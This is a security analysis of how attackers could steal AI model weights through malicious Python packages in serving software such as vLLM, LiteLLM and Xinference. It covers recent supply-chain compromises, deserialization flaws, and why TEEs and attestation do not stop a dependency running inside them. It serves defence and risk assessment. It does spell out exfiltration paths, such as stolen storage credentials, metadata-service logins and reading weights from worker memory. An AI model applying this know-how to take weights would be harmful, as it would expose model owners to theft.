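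Like the malware in version 1.82.8 in March, the new malware ran every time Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two components, a credential stealer and a backdoor. The malware had more targets than in March. Cornelißen mentions passwords saved in web browsers, tokens for AI developer tools and the credentials that a cloud provider issues to the machine. The malware also queried the gateway's database for the keys to its model providers. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised to Steal Cloud and AI* (2026) similarly lists cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI provider keys.

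Users downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to Wiz findings cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying the stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz identified this as LLMjacking, a known crime in which thieves run AI models on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. When the article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. GitGuardian said in November that no source had linked the October attack to the one in March.

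### Has anyone stolen weights this way?

The published target lists for all three attacks include credentials and settings, but not weight files, model directories or GPU memory. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of anyone stealing model weights through a malicious package in a serving framework or gateway.

The data stolen in March also suggests that the attackers took credentials rather than model weights. Hudson Rock and GitGuardian describe environment variables, access keys, passwords and configuration files. The archive holds 433,909 files in 153 gigabytes, an average of about 350 kilobytes a file, whereas even a small model of 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. The average could hide a few very large files, but a model would have been a remarkable find among so many text files, and neither company reports one.

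TechRadar reports that Hudson Rock examined 195 terabytes of stolen material before releasing the 153-gigabyte archive, but the larger figure is more likely a mistake than evidence of stolen models. It would be enough space for almost a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model, yet Hudson Rock's own analysis mentions only the smaller figure. If 195 terabytes is meant to be the archive's size before compression, the files would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 1,300, which is a lot even for repetitive text.

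However, most of this evidence comes from machines with few or no private weights on them. The identified captures came from build pipelines, which seldom hold weights, and LiteLLM is a gateway. The archive therefore gives little indication of what an attacker would do on a server that held a valuable model. Xinference offers a better test, but much less is public about it.

### From stolen credentials to stored weights

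An attacker can also obtain weights without accessing the server that runs the model. Servers that fetch weights at startup usually read them from cloud storage, which requires a credential. Anyone who steals that credential may be able to download the same files.

On a cloud server, this credential often comes from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that issues temporary logins to the machine. Any program on the server can request one, and the October malware did. The login's permissions depend on the role the company has given the machine. A model server's role must include read access to the weights if the server uses this login to fetch them. A gateway doesn't need that access, but companies often grant machines more access than they need. An engineer's laptop or a build pipeline may also hold keys to the same storage, so malware there could give an attacker access to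 the weights even if the machine doesn't store them.

The theft would then look like an ordinary download from the storage service to an outside computer. It wouldn't pass through the model server, so a company that watched only that server's outgoing traffic would miss it. A company that keeps and reads the storage service's logs might find it there.

The European Commission case shows that thieves in the same campaign followed this path for other kinds of data. They went from a compromised scanner to a cloud account and left with 91.7 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about the size of a model with 46 billion parameters:

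91.7 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 2 bytes per parameter ≈ 46 × 10⁹ parameters

A leading model could be twenty or more times larger, so its owner would be more likely to notice the download. But many companies have fine-tuned models of 46 billion parameters or fewer, and for them the Commission case is a fairly close precedent.

A stolen login does not always let a thief download the weights. Temporary logins usually expire within hours, although a permanent key works until someone cancels it. A company can also configure its storage to refuse requests from outside its network. Ordinary storage encryption is little help by itself, because the service typically decrypts the files for anyone with a valid login. It helps more if the owner encrypts the weights separately and releases the decryption key only to an approved TEE, because a thief with only the storage login could not decrypt the files.

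### Are thieves uninterested, or has nobody noticed?

The simplest explanation for the lack of stolen weights is that these attackers did not want them. Trend Micro concluded that the March campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through the developer tools it depended on. The October attacker was interested in AI but targeted access keys. Wang's account of the search inside LiteLLM's own systems and Wiz's of the stolen Amazon logins both describe someone who wanted to use models through another person's account.

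Stealing keys rather than weights makes sense for a criminal. A key is a short string that gives immediate access to a leading model on someone else's hardware, and it is probably easy to resell. A 1-terabyte model takes far longer to copy, and the thief then needs the hardware to run it. Presumably few people would pay for the weights and be able to use them.

Another possible explanation is that someone has stolen weights and nobody has noticed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that without the memory bug in March, the attackers would still have been collecting secrets undetected. This is probably too strong, since LiteLLM's team learned of the October malware within about 80 minutes, and nobody has reported a similar bug in it. Security companies watch popular packages closely, and code that steals from every machine it reaches gives them many chances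 to find it.

However, the quieter stages of these attacks went unnoticed for longer. The October attacker had owner-level access to LiteLLM's repositories for eleven days, and according to Wang, the company discovered the intrusion only after the malicious release appeared. The attackers who compromised Trivy also kept access that Aqua believed it had removed. These attackers might well have succeeded if they had wanted to copy some files and leave instead of publishing malware. A thief interested in one company's weights could also choose a less popular package, or write code that did nothing on most machines.

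How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Call that probability *q*. If no report has appeared, then

odds of a theft after the silence = odds before × (1 − q)

The absence of reports cuts the odds of a theft to a tenth of their earlier value if nine thefts in ten would come to light, but only by a fifth if two in ten would. For mass-market malware like that of 2026, *q* is probably high, since researchers took the code apart within hours and others later obtained the stolen files. It could be quite low for a state-backed group after a single model, because the group would have no reason to publish or sell the weights, and the owner might never discover the theft or might prefer not to disclose it.

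So the attackers of March, April and October were most likely after only credentials. None of them seems to have tried to steal weights, so these attacks are not evidence that packages are a poor way to do it.

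## What can a dependency reach inside a running model server?

The malware that attackers put into Xinference in April stole credentials, configuration files and other sensitive data. The published list of targets does not include model weights, but the malware could probably have read those too. A dependency's code has the same access as the program that imports it, and some of the programs in a model server hold the weights. On an ordinary server without a trusted execution environment (TEE), almost any installed package can access a complete copy.

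### One process, one set of permissions

When a program imports a package, Python runs the package's code inside the program's own process. The operating system gives each process an address space, which is the memory it can read and write, and a user account, which determines the files it can open. It doesn't track which package an instruction came from, so a small date-formatting library inside a GPU worker has the same access as vLLM's own code.

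Python does not keep packages from reading each other's data, as a phone does with apps. Its developers once offered a restricted mode for untrusted code but disabled it in 2003 because of security holes they could not easily fix. Programmers can mark part of a package as private by starting its name with an underscore, but Python does not enforce this. Compiled packages, such as GPU libraries, have even fewer limits because they can read the process's memory directly.

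vLLM makes a feature of this openness. Companies often want to change how vLLM works without maintaining their own copy of it, and vLLM (2025) recommends plugins for this purpose. A plugin is an installed package that can replace parts of vLLM's code while it runs. At startup, vLLM searches all the installed packages for plugins and calls each one it finds. Embedl's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin*, a guide from a company that speeds up AI models, notes that this happens in every worker before the model loads. An operator can supply a list of approved plugins, but without one, vLLM loads most kinds automatically. The list would not stop a malicious package that vLLM imports for some other reason, because any imported package can make the same changes without the plugin system.

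Running the server under an ordinary user account rather than as root protects the rest of the machine. Some servers run as root. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that attackers could combine with others to run code as root on a Triton server. But an ordinary account does little to protect the weights, because the server's account must be able to read them.

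### From storage to the GPU

The weights usually start in cloud storage or on a model-sharing site, and operators commonly give the download credential to the whole server. In an example from Red Hat, which sells a server based on vLLM, the command that starts the container passes in the access token as an environment variable and attaches the folder where the server keeps downloaded models. Every process in the container can normally read both. A logging package could use the token to download the model without accessing the process that runs it.

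The next copy is on the server's local disk, unless the operator streams the weights straight into memory. Any program running under the server's account can usually open the weight files. This copy is probably the most convenient to steal, because it is complete and already in a standard format. Disk encryption protects against someone who steals the drive, but the operating system decrypts the files for every program with permission to read them. If the owner encrypts the files separately, the disk holds no readable copy, but some program on the server must have the key and decrypt them.

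At startup, the workers read the weight files into host memory and copy the weights to the GPUs. Any package inside a worker can then read the unencrypted weights. Code in another process normally can't, because the operating system keeps each process's memory separate. Linux has a debugging feature that can let one program read the memory of another running under the same account, although many systems restrict it. The copy in host memory is mostly temporary, but Linux also keeps recently read files in spare memory, where any program with permission to open those files can read them.

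The last copy is in GPU memory. The GPU's driver keeps each process's GPU memory separate, much as the operating system does for ordinary memory, but it doesn't separate packages within a worker. PyTorch stores the model as an object that lists every block of weights by name, and any code in the worker can look up that object. If the operator rounds the weights to 8 bits while loading them, the GPUs hold only the rounded version, which may be less valuable than the copy on disk.

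Stealing the weights is harder for someone who reads the GPU's memory from outside the server. Jain and colleagues consider attackers who tap the connection between the host and the GPU, or who reach the GPU from a neighbouring machine. These attackers get raw bytes without PyTorch's record of which block is where, although the usual layout is regular enough for them to work out where each block is. CloakLM scrambles the layout to make this harder. The serving software still needs the correct layout to run the model, so it can read the weights in their normal order, and so can every package inside it. CloakLM's design assumes that the serving software can be trusted, so it offers no protection against a malicious dependency.

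### When several GPUs share a model

A worker in a large deployment holds only part of the model. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* uses the example of a model with 405 billion parameters on 16 GPUs. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, so each worker holds

810 gigabytes ÷ 16 ≈ 51 gigabytes.

Code that read the GPU memory of a single worker would get one sixteenth of the model, which is not usable by itself.

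The general rule depends on how the operator divides the work. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs. Data parallelism runs several copies of the model side by side. If *TP* is the number of GPUs that share each layer and *PP* is the number of groups of layers, then for a typical model

share of the weights in each worker ≈ 1 / (TP × PP)

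Running more copies of a model does not reduce the share of the weights that each worker holds. In another of vLLM's examples, eight GPUs run four copies of a model, with each copy split across two GPUs. Each worker holds half the weights, so code running in two workers with different halves could read the whole model.

Splitting the model across workers does little to stop a malicious package, because every worker runs the same software. A package that all 16 workers import can read all 16 parts. It may not need to gather the parts from every worker, since each machine usually has access to the complete set of model files. By default, vLLM's workers open the full files and keep only their own slices.

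A model that spans several machines also depends on the network between them. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all communication between machines is insecure by default and that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. An attacker who controls one machine in the group is already on that network.

### When the web server runs separately

vLLM doesn't run its web server in the same process as the model. A typical server with four GPUs has six processes: the web server, an engine core that contains the scheduler, and four GPU workers. Only the workers load the weights, so if an attacker exploits a mistake in the code that parses web requests, the attacker's code starts in a process with no weights in its memory.

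This separation protects less against a malicious package. All six processes normally use the same installed packages, account and files, so code in the web process can usually open the weight files on disk even though it can't read the workers' memory. Malicious code can also run in the other processes. vLLM's *Plugin System* explains that every process vLLM creates needs to load the plugins, and a startup hook like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8 would run in each Python process too.

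Endpoint plugins, which add new web addresses to the server, are an exception because vLLM loads them only in the web process, and only if the operator has named them. The developers chose this stricter rule because these plugins could expose more of the server to the network. Plugins that run in the processes holding the weights still load by default.

### Which dependencies can reach the most?

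The table ranks some common dependencies by what each can reach from the process where it normally runs.

| Dependency | Where it normally runs | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPU library, such as FlashInfer or PyTorch | Every GPU worker | The worker's share in GPU memory, and the files on disk |
| Tokenizer library | vLLM's web process, and often the workers | The files on disk, and GPU memory if a worker imports it |
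| Logging package used only by the web server | The web process | The files on disk, if the web server's account can open them |
| Package in a gateway on another machine | The gateway | None, unless the gateway holds a key to the storage |

What a tokenizer can reach depends on the framework. vLLM tokenizes in the web process, but its workers also import the Hugging Face library that supplies many tokenizers, because that library supplies model settings too. In Xinference, the worker loads the tokenizer. The security company VulnCheck describes a flaw in Xinference that let anyone with permission to launch a model supply a tokenizer containing their own code, which then ran with the worker's privileges. Xinference fixed the flaw in version 2.12.0.

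This ranking is a better guide to the risk from flaws in honest packages than from malicious ones. An attacker who exploits a flaw at first gets access only to the process where the flawed code runs. A malicious package can add a startup hook or plugin that runs in the workers, whether the package handles logging or GPU arithmetic. So the risk from a malicious package depends less on its purpose than on whether the operator has installed it on the model server. A package on a separate gateway has no weights to read, but the separation no longer protects the weights if the operator installs the gateway in the same Python environment as the serving framework.

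### The same flaw, copied between frameworks

An outsider who exploits a bug in legitimate software to run code inside a worker can read the same data as a malicious dependency running there. But the outsider first has to find a way to send something to the server, whereas a malicious package is already running on it.

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reported that the security company Oligo had found nearly identical flaws in several serving frameworks. The frameworks used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to pass Python objects between processes. The receiving process rebuilt each object with pickle, without checking who had sent it. Because a pickle can make Python call functions, anyone who could send a message to that process could run code in it.

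The flaw had spread because developers copied files from one project to another. SGLang's vulnerable file began "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. Copied code doesn't appear in a list of dependencies, so checking SGLang's packages for known flaws would not have shown that this file shared vLLM's flaw. A fix in vLLM also wouldn't reach SGLang until SGLang's developers copied it.

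| Software | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | Before the October 2024 patch | Meta replaced pickle with JSON, which holds only data |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | 0.5.2 to 0.8.5.post1, with the old V0 engine | Use the V1 engine, or 0.10.0 and later |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | Before 0.18.2 | NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from a trusted sender |
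| Modular Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | Before the June 2025 patch | Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format |
| SGLang | Still affected in November 2025 | Incomplete at that time |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Still affected in November 2025 | None at that time |

Lumelsky counts the vLLM flaw as fixed in May 2025, because vLLM had made the unaffected V1 engine the default. But according to MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), V1 had already been the default since version 0.8.0, and the maintainers decided not to fix the old engine because the change would have been invasive and they expected few people to use the affected setup. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* lists 0.10.0 as the first fixed version, so the flawed code seems to have stayed in vLLM for some time after the disclosure.

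The vLLM flaw was also narrower than the word "critical" in Lumelsky's article suggests. It affected only models split across several machines with tensor parallelism, and the attacker had to control the primary machine or be on the same network. MITRE describes it mainly as a way to spread from the primary machine to the others. A malicious dependency on the primary machine could have used it this way even if the other machines' software was clean. Similarly, Lumelsky cites a severity score of 9.3 for TensorRT-LLM, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) specifies that the attacker needs local access to the server.

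Lumelsky says that an attacker could "exfiltrate model data or secrets" from a vulnerable server. Oligo's demonstrations on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max show code running on the server, but not anyone copying a model. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, and Lumelsky writes that some clearly belonged to production systems. Plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ, so this isn't a count of vulnerable model servers.

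Developers have continued to find flaws of this kind. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more in SGLang, each in an optional feature. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May NVIDIA disclosed another unsafe use of incoming data in TensorRT-LLM. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) lists versions before 1.2 as affected. By July SGLang had another flaw. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported that it had no patch and that the maintainers had not replied. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, but SGLang still used pickle for internal messages by default.

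### NVIDIA Triton

In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) that together could let an outsider without a login take over a Triton server. The flaws were in the Python backend, the plug-in that runs models written in Python. Some other backends also use it, so an operator could be exposed without serving any Python models directly.

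The flaws affect all versions before 25.07, according to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability Chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server Enables Complete AI Server Takeover*. NVIDIA released the fix on 4 August, and Wiz advised users to update both Triton and its Python backend to 25.07. One of the three flaws scored only 5.9 out of 10 by itself, so an operator who patched the highest-scoring flaws first might have left it for later.

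Triton already ran the model's code in a separate process from the part of the backend that receives requests. However, the two processes exchange data through shared memory for speed, and the flaws let an attacker interfere with that memory. Wiz lists model theft first among the possible consequences, ahead of stealing users' data and changing the model's answers. It withheld the last technical details of the takeover and did not report copying a model, but an attacker in full control of the server could read any model files the server could read.

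### CVE-2026-61539 in Xinference

The Xinference flaw, published on 21 August 2026, required even less of an attacker. When a Llama 3 model's reply contained a call to an outside tool, Xinference executed part of the reply as Python code. A user who could influence that reply through a prompt could therefore run commands on the server without logging in. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

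Xinference fixed the flaw in version 2.7.0. The description in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61539* lists version 2.5.0 and earlier as affected, while Lutra Security lists everything below 2.7.0. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the three versions that OSV lists as malicious, 2.6.0 to 2.6.2, are between those two cutoffs.

Those malicious releases also led some users back to the flawed code. In April, BeyondMachines' *Xinference PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* advised users to return to version 2.5.0, which it called the last safe release. The advice was reasonable at the time because 2.5.0 did not contain the credential stealer. But that version was affected by CVE-2026-61539, so anyone who followed the advice and then stopped updating would have remained vulnerable.

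According to the published description, an attacker's commands run in the Xinference server process. The description does not mention model theft, but the flawed code is in the part of Xinference that handles language models, so the commands would probably run close to the weights. They would at least have the server's access to its model files. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) reports that CISA had recorded no exploitation by 24 August, but rated the potential technical impact as "total" and judged that attackers could automate the attack.

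## Why does hardware isolation not stop a dependency inside it?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights from people and programs outside it, including the cloud provider that runs the machine. A malicious dependency runs inside the TEE because the model's owner installed it with the rest of the serving software. It has the same access to the decrypted weights as vLLM.

This can happen without any hardware failure. In an invented example, a company rents GPUs from a cloud provider to serve a private 1-terabyte model with vLLM. It runs vLLM in a TEE so that the provider can't see the weights. An attacker steals a publishing token from the maintainer of a tokenizer library and uploads a new release containing extra code. The company's next build installs that release.

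### Measuring and approving the image

The company builds its container image and calculates the image's measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software. A hash function turns data of any size into a number of fixed length, 384 bits for the common SHA-384. Changing a single byte of the image gives a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make two images with the same hash.

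Software often loads in stages, and the system can combine the hashes of the stages into a chain. If c₁, c₂, …, cₙ are the pieces in loading order, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end, then

M₀ = 0

Mₖ = H(Mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(cₖ))

The last value, Mₙ, depends on every piece and on their order. Software that loads late can extend the chain but can't remove an earlier entry.

The tampered library is a few files among many thousands, and the hash covers them all. The company tests the image, finds nothing wrong because the library still splits text into tokens correctly, and adds the hash to its list of approved values. A colleague who rebuilt the image from the same packages to check it would get the same hash, because both copies would contain the tampered library.

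Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for attackers, because whatever attackers add there ends up next to the decrypted weights. The companies cite a 2016 conference talk about Intel's enclaves. The talk showed a build setup that fetched its tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have swapped the tools for malicious ones.

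### Isolating the memory

The provider now starts the company's image in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer, and a program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one physical machine. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every VM it runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, features of those companies' server processors, prevent this by encrypting the VM's memory and refusing attempts by the hypervisor or the host's operating system to read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a TEE turns off debugging features that would let the host watch or alter the program as it runs.

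Encryption doesn't hide data from software inside the VM, because the processor decrypts data whenever a program there reads it. The tokenizer library therefore gets unencrypted data, just as vLLM does. The VM has its own operating system with ordinary processes, accounts and files, and a package can reach as much through them as it could on an unprotected server. Intel's older SGX design isolates a single program instead of a whole VM, which leaves less software inside the protected area, but the program's dependencies still run there.

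Isolation can even make the malicious code harder to find. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that memory inspection, disk scraping and administrators' debugging tools on the host can't expose what is running in the TEE. This is by design, but it also prevents the provider's security staff from scanning the VM's memory for malware, so the company would have to run its own monitoring inside the VM.

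### Extending the TEE to the GPU

A CPU's TEE doesn't cover the GPUs, which are separate devices. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), this extends the trust boundary from the CPU to the GPU, so one protected domain covers the whole computation. The GPU feature relies on a CPU with TDX or AMD's equivalent.

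*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the VM and the GPU connect. When the VM starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it and the firmware on the GPU establish a shared secret key. Each side then encrypts everything it sends to the other. The data usually passes through a "bounce buffer", an area of shared memory that the host can read but that holds only encrypted data. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can instead encrypt the connection directly if the CPU supports it. The GPU also disables its performance counters and debugging port, and it runs no programs until it has passed its own attestation.

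Large models need several GPUs, so the connections between GPUs matter too. On Hopper, eight GPUs can share one confidential VM, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Release notes from August 2025 limited each confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU (NVIDIA, 2025), but NVIDIA's newer documentation allows eight. Eight B200s have roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the company's model. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection for a whole rack of Rubin, the newest generation.

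NVIDIA's documents are less clear about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Jain and colleagues write that it does not, because encrypting and decrypting the weights on every pass would be too slow. In their account, the hardware controls who may read the memory, but the weights are stored there unencrypted. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, but does not clearly state what happens in the memory itself. One passage mentions keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest that the GPU's memory is encrypted.

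The claim is correct for the H100 and most likely for the B200. Both have their memory chips in the same package as the processor, where common tools for tapping a connection can't easily reach. NVIDIA's release notes list an exception, the RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but they list no such feature for the H100 or B200.

Hardware isolation does not stop the tokenizer library, because the library runs inside the VM. Encrypted GPU memory would hinder someone probing the chips, but a program inside the VM requests data from the driver and receives it unencrypted.

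### Attestation and key release

The company's VM is now running with the tampered library in it, but it has no usable weights. The provider's storage holds an encrypted copy of the model. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first key. The second key stays in a key management service, which controls access to the first key.

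To get the model's key in NVIDIA's architecture, an agent inside the VM collects signed evidence from the CPU and GPU and sends it to a key broker outside the VM. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with a list of known-good values and can ask NVIDIA or Intel to check the parts about their own hardware. If everything matches, the broker issues a token, which the agent exchanges for the key.

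The signatures are hard to fake. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company builds a private signing key into each GPU and never exposes it to software. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the signed report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The key service encrypts its reply with that key, so the host can pass the reply along but can't read it.

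Leaving out the messages back and forth, the rule is

release the key if the signature is valid and M ∈ A

where M is the measurement in the report and A is the company's list of approved measurements. In the example, the signature is valid because the hardware is genuine. M is in A because the company put it there. The service releases the key.

The evidence from the GPU covers its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA supplies the values to compare it with. The approved value for the container image comes only from the company deploying it. Neither the chip makers nor the cloud provider vouches for the tokenizer library.

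### Decrypting the weights

The serving software now decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPUs. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) states that inference inside a TEE still uses unencrypted weights. The tampered library starts along with vLLM's workers and can read the same weights.

The model's key may also be exposed. In the last step of NVIDIA's design, a component in the VM passes the key unencrypted to the AI container, so other code in that container may be able to read it. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, which is far less data to steal than the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept storing the encrypted weights somewhere less secure than the TEE, which is reasonable as long as the key stays secret. An owner who is worried about malicious dependencies should protect the encrypted copies too. Decrypting the weights in a small separate program that imports very few packages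 would also help, although the workers would still have to hold the decrypted weights afterwards.

### A library swapped after approval

Suppose the tokenizer library was clean when the company built and approved its image, but an attacker who controls the provider's host later replaces the library in the stored copy. When the TEE starts from this copy, the hardware calculates a different measurement, which is not on the company's list. The key service refuses the request, so the server runs but the weights stay encrypted.

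| Check | Library tampered with before approval | Library swapped after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Works | Works |
| Measurement | Correct hash of the tampered image | Correct hash of the altered image |
| Signature on the report | Valid | Valid |
| Comparison with the approved list | Match | No match |
| Key for the weights | Released | Withheld |

The hardware did its job in both cases. The results differ only because of what the company had approved.

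Attestation catches the swap only if the owner's rules are strict enough. An owner can approve exact measurements or any image that carries the owner's signature. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a model provider that ships a signed container image along with the encrypted model. Accepting any signed image saves the owner from approving each new version separately, but it makes the check only as reliable as the signing process. According to Wang's account of the October 2026 attack, LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. A key service that accepted everything from such a pipeline would have accepted that release too.

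According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup. If the server later downloads a plugin, or the custom code that comes with some models, the startup report doesn't cover it. The owner needs to put all the code into the image before measuring it, or use a system that also measures what the server loads later.

Once the company discovers the tampered library, it has to build a clean image and remove the old image's measurement from the approved list. Otherwise, the old image would still qualify for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which someone restarts a retired enclave with a known flaw and uses the flaw to get at the weights. An attacker with access to the host could do the same with an image that contained a malicious package. Removing the measurement prevents this, but it doesn't help with weights the attacker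 has already taken.

### What an approved measurement means

Attestation shows the owner which code is running, but not whether that code is harmless. The owner has to determine that before approving the code, and a hash can't help because it identifies malicious and harmless files equally precisely.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic build their threat model around attackers outside the TEE who control the host machines, the network and the storage. They also assume that the model's owner, its users and the service provider don't trust one another. A malicious dependency doesn't fit this model well, because it isn't one of these parties and it runs inside the TEE as part of a program they have agreed to trust.

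Their paper does address the problem, however, by setting requirements for the software. The program in the enclave must do only what inference strictly requires with the weights, and in particular must not leak them through its connection to the outside. The hardware does not enforce this. According to the paper, flaws in the Linux kernel, container base images or core libraries such as PyTorch would endanger the enclave, and so would an upstream supply-chain compromise of any third-party code in the image. The tokenizer library in the example is a case of the latter.

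NVIDIA's architecture guide also excludes application vulnerabilities from what the system protects against, because the TEE only ensures that the verified software is what runs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds that high-assurance deployments may still need source review or a third-party audit.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to behave correctly for the protection to hold. A confidential VM removes the provider's hypervisor, operating system and staff from it, but the CPU, the GPU and their firmware stay in, as do the VM's own operating system, vLLM and the hundred or so packages that come with vLLM. In one of the setups in NVIDIA's documentation, meant for AI labs with dedicated hosts, the lab's own host software and administrators also remain trusted, so malware on the host could matter as well as malware in the image.

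RAND's top two levels require more than attestation. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the code in the TEE must be "prespecified, audited, and signed", and the audit must ensure that the code doesn't leak the weights. The company's tampered image is prespecified, and the company could easily have signed it. Only the audit could have revealed the problem. The audit is also the only one of the three requirements that a computer can't check by comparing numbers, and by far the most work for an image with this many packages.

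At the same levels, RAND wants the key that encrypts the weights to be created and kept inside a TEE. This stops an administrator from copying the key, but doesn't by itself stop a dependency in the same TEE from doing so.

A different hardware design could keep the weights from some dependencies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an accelerator that is the only device able to decrypt the weights, while programs on the CPU just pass encrypted data to it. A tokenizer library on the CPU would then have no decrypted weights in its own memory to read. NVIDIA's current GPUs don't work this way with vLLM, because the software in the confidential VM handles the decrypted weights and controls the GPU. Even in the stricter design, the code running on the accelerator would have to be trustworthy, and for a language model that includes a lot of third-party code.

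### What a TEE does protect against

A company that runs its model on someone else's hardware has good reason to want a working TEE, because it blocks threats other than malicious dependencies. Without one, an administrator at the cloud provider, or an attacker who has taken over the provider's systems, could read the weights from the server's memory. Another customer on the same server who broke out of their own VM might also be able to.

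It also limits what a thief can do with a stolen storage login, because the thief's own computer can't produce a report with an approved measurement.

A stolen administrator's login is more dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to allow decryption from elsewhere, and decrypts them, all without compromising the TEE. An owner who runs the key service on their own machine avoids this risk, but must then build it securely and check attestation reports correctly, neither of which is easy.

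A TEE with an exact list of approved measurements also fixes the software to a known version, since any later change to the approved image would change its hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that one well-designed enclave program can load many different models and might seldom need to change. Fewer updates mean fewer chances to take in a malicious release, but the owner also waits longer for security fixes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. If the log included measurements, the company could use it after an incident to work out which servers had run the tampered image.

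The paper's reference design also limits the enclave's communication to one predefined channel to the host, where the owner can restrict what leaves. A confidential VM with an ordinary network connection has no such limit, and NVIDIA puts network security outside the scope of its architecture. Whether the tokenizer library can send the weights anywhere therefore depends on how the company has set up the network.

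Speed is no longer much of a reason to run inference without a TEE. Jain and colleagues, writing in June 2026, cite a slowdown of about 10 to 20 per cent for confidential computing and suggest that this is why most inference runs without it. NVIDIA has since published a test on its B300 GPUs, using SGLang and a model with 397 billion parameters. Throughput fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent depending on the workload, with an average of just under 4 per cent across the 14 settings. However, NVIDIA was testing its own product, and it used versions of SGLang and FlashInfer modified for confidential computing.

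### CloakLM and the trusted serving stack

CloakLM, the defence that scrambles the layout of weights in GPU memory, relies on a similar assumption about software. Jain and colleagues state that they trust the host's operating system, drivers and serving software, and they exclude any attack that begins with a compromise of the host.

CloakLM seems to work well against attackers who read raw memory from outside the server. Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory and tried to rebuild the model from it. They gave the attacker the model's architecture and one correct pair of input and output to check the result against. In about eight hours, they could rebuild models of up to 11 gigabytes with ordinary vLLM, but not even a 64-megabyte model with CloakLM. The scrambling took between 1.5 and 3 seconds and didn't measurably slow down the model's answers. They describe the aim as making theft harder,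 not impossible.

Their threat model includes a malicious package, but on a machine other than the model server. They mention the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, as an example of how an attacker might get onto the server's network. The same kind of package on the model server itself would be part of the software they trust.

### Attacks that break a TEE from outside

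Researchers have also defeated TEEs without any malicious code inside them. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked a small neural network in an Intel SGX enclave. They assumed full control of the host's operating system, which let them pause the enclave after every instruction and record which areas of memory it used. Some mathematical functions take different code paths for different inputs, so the record revealed information about the weights. They recovered all the weights in the first layer, with an average error below 1 per cent, using about 20 queries per input for each weight. The network had only 11 inputs and ran on a CPU, so this is far from stealing a large language model from a set of GPUs.

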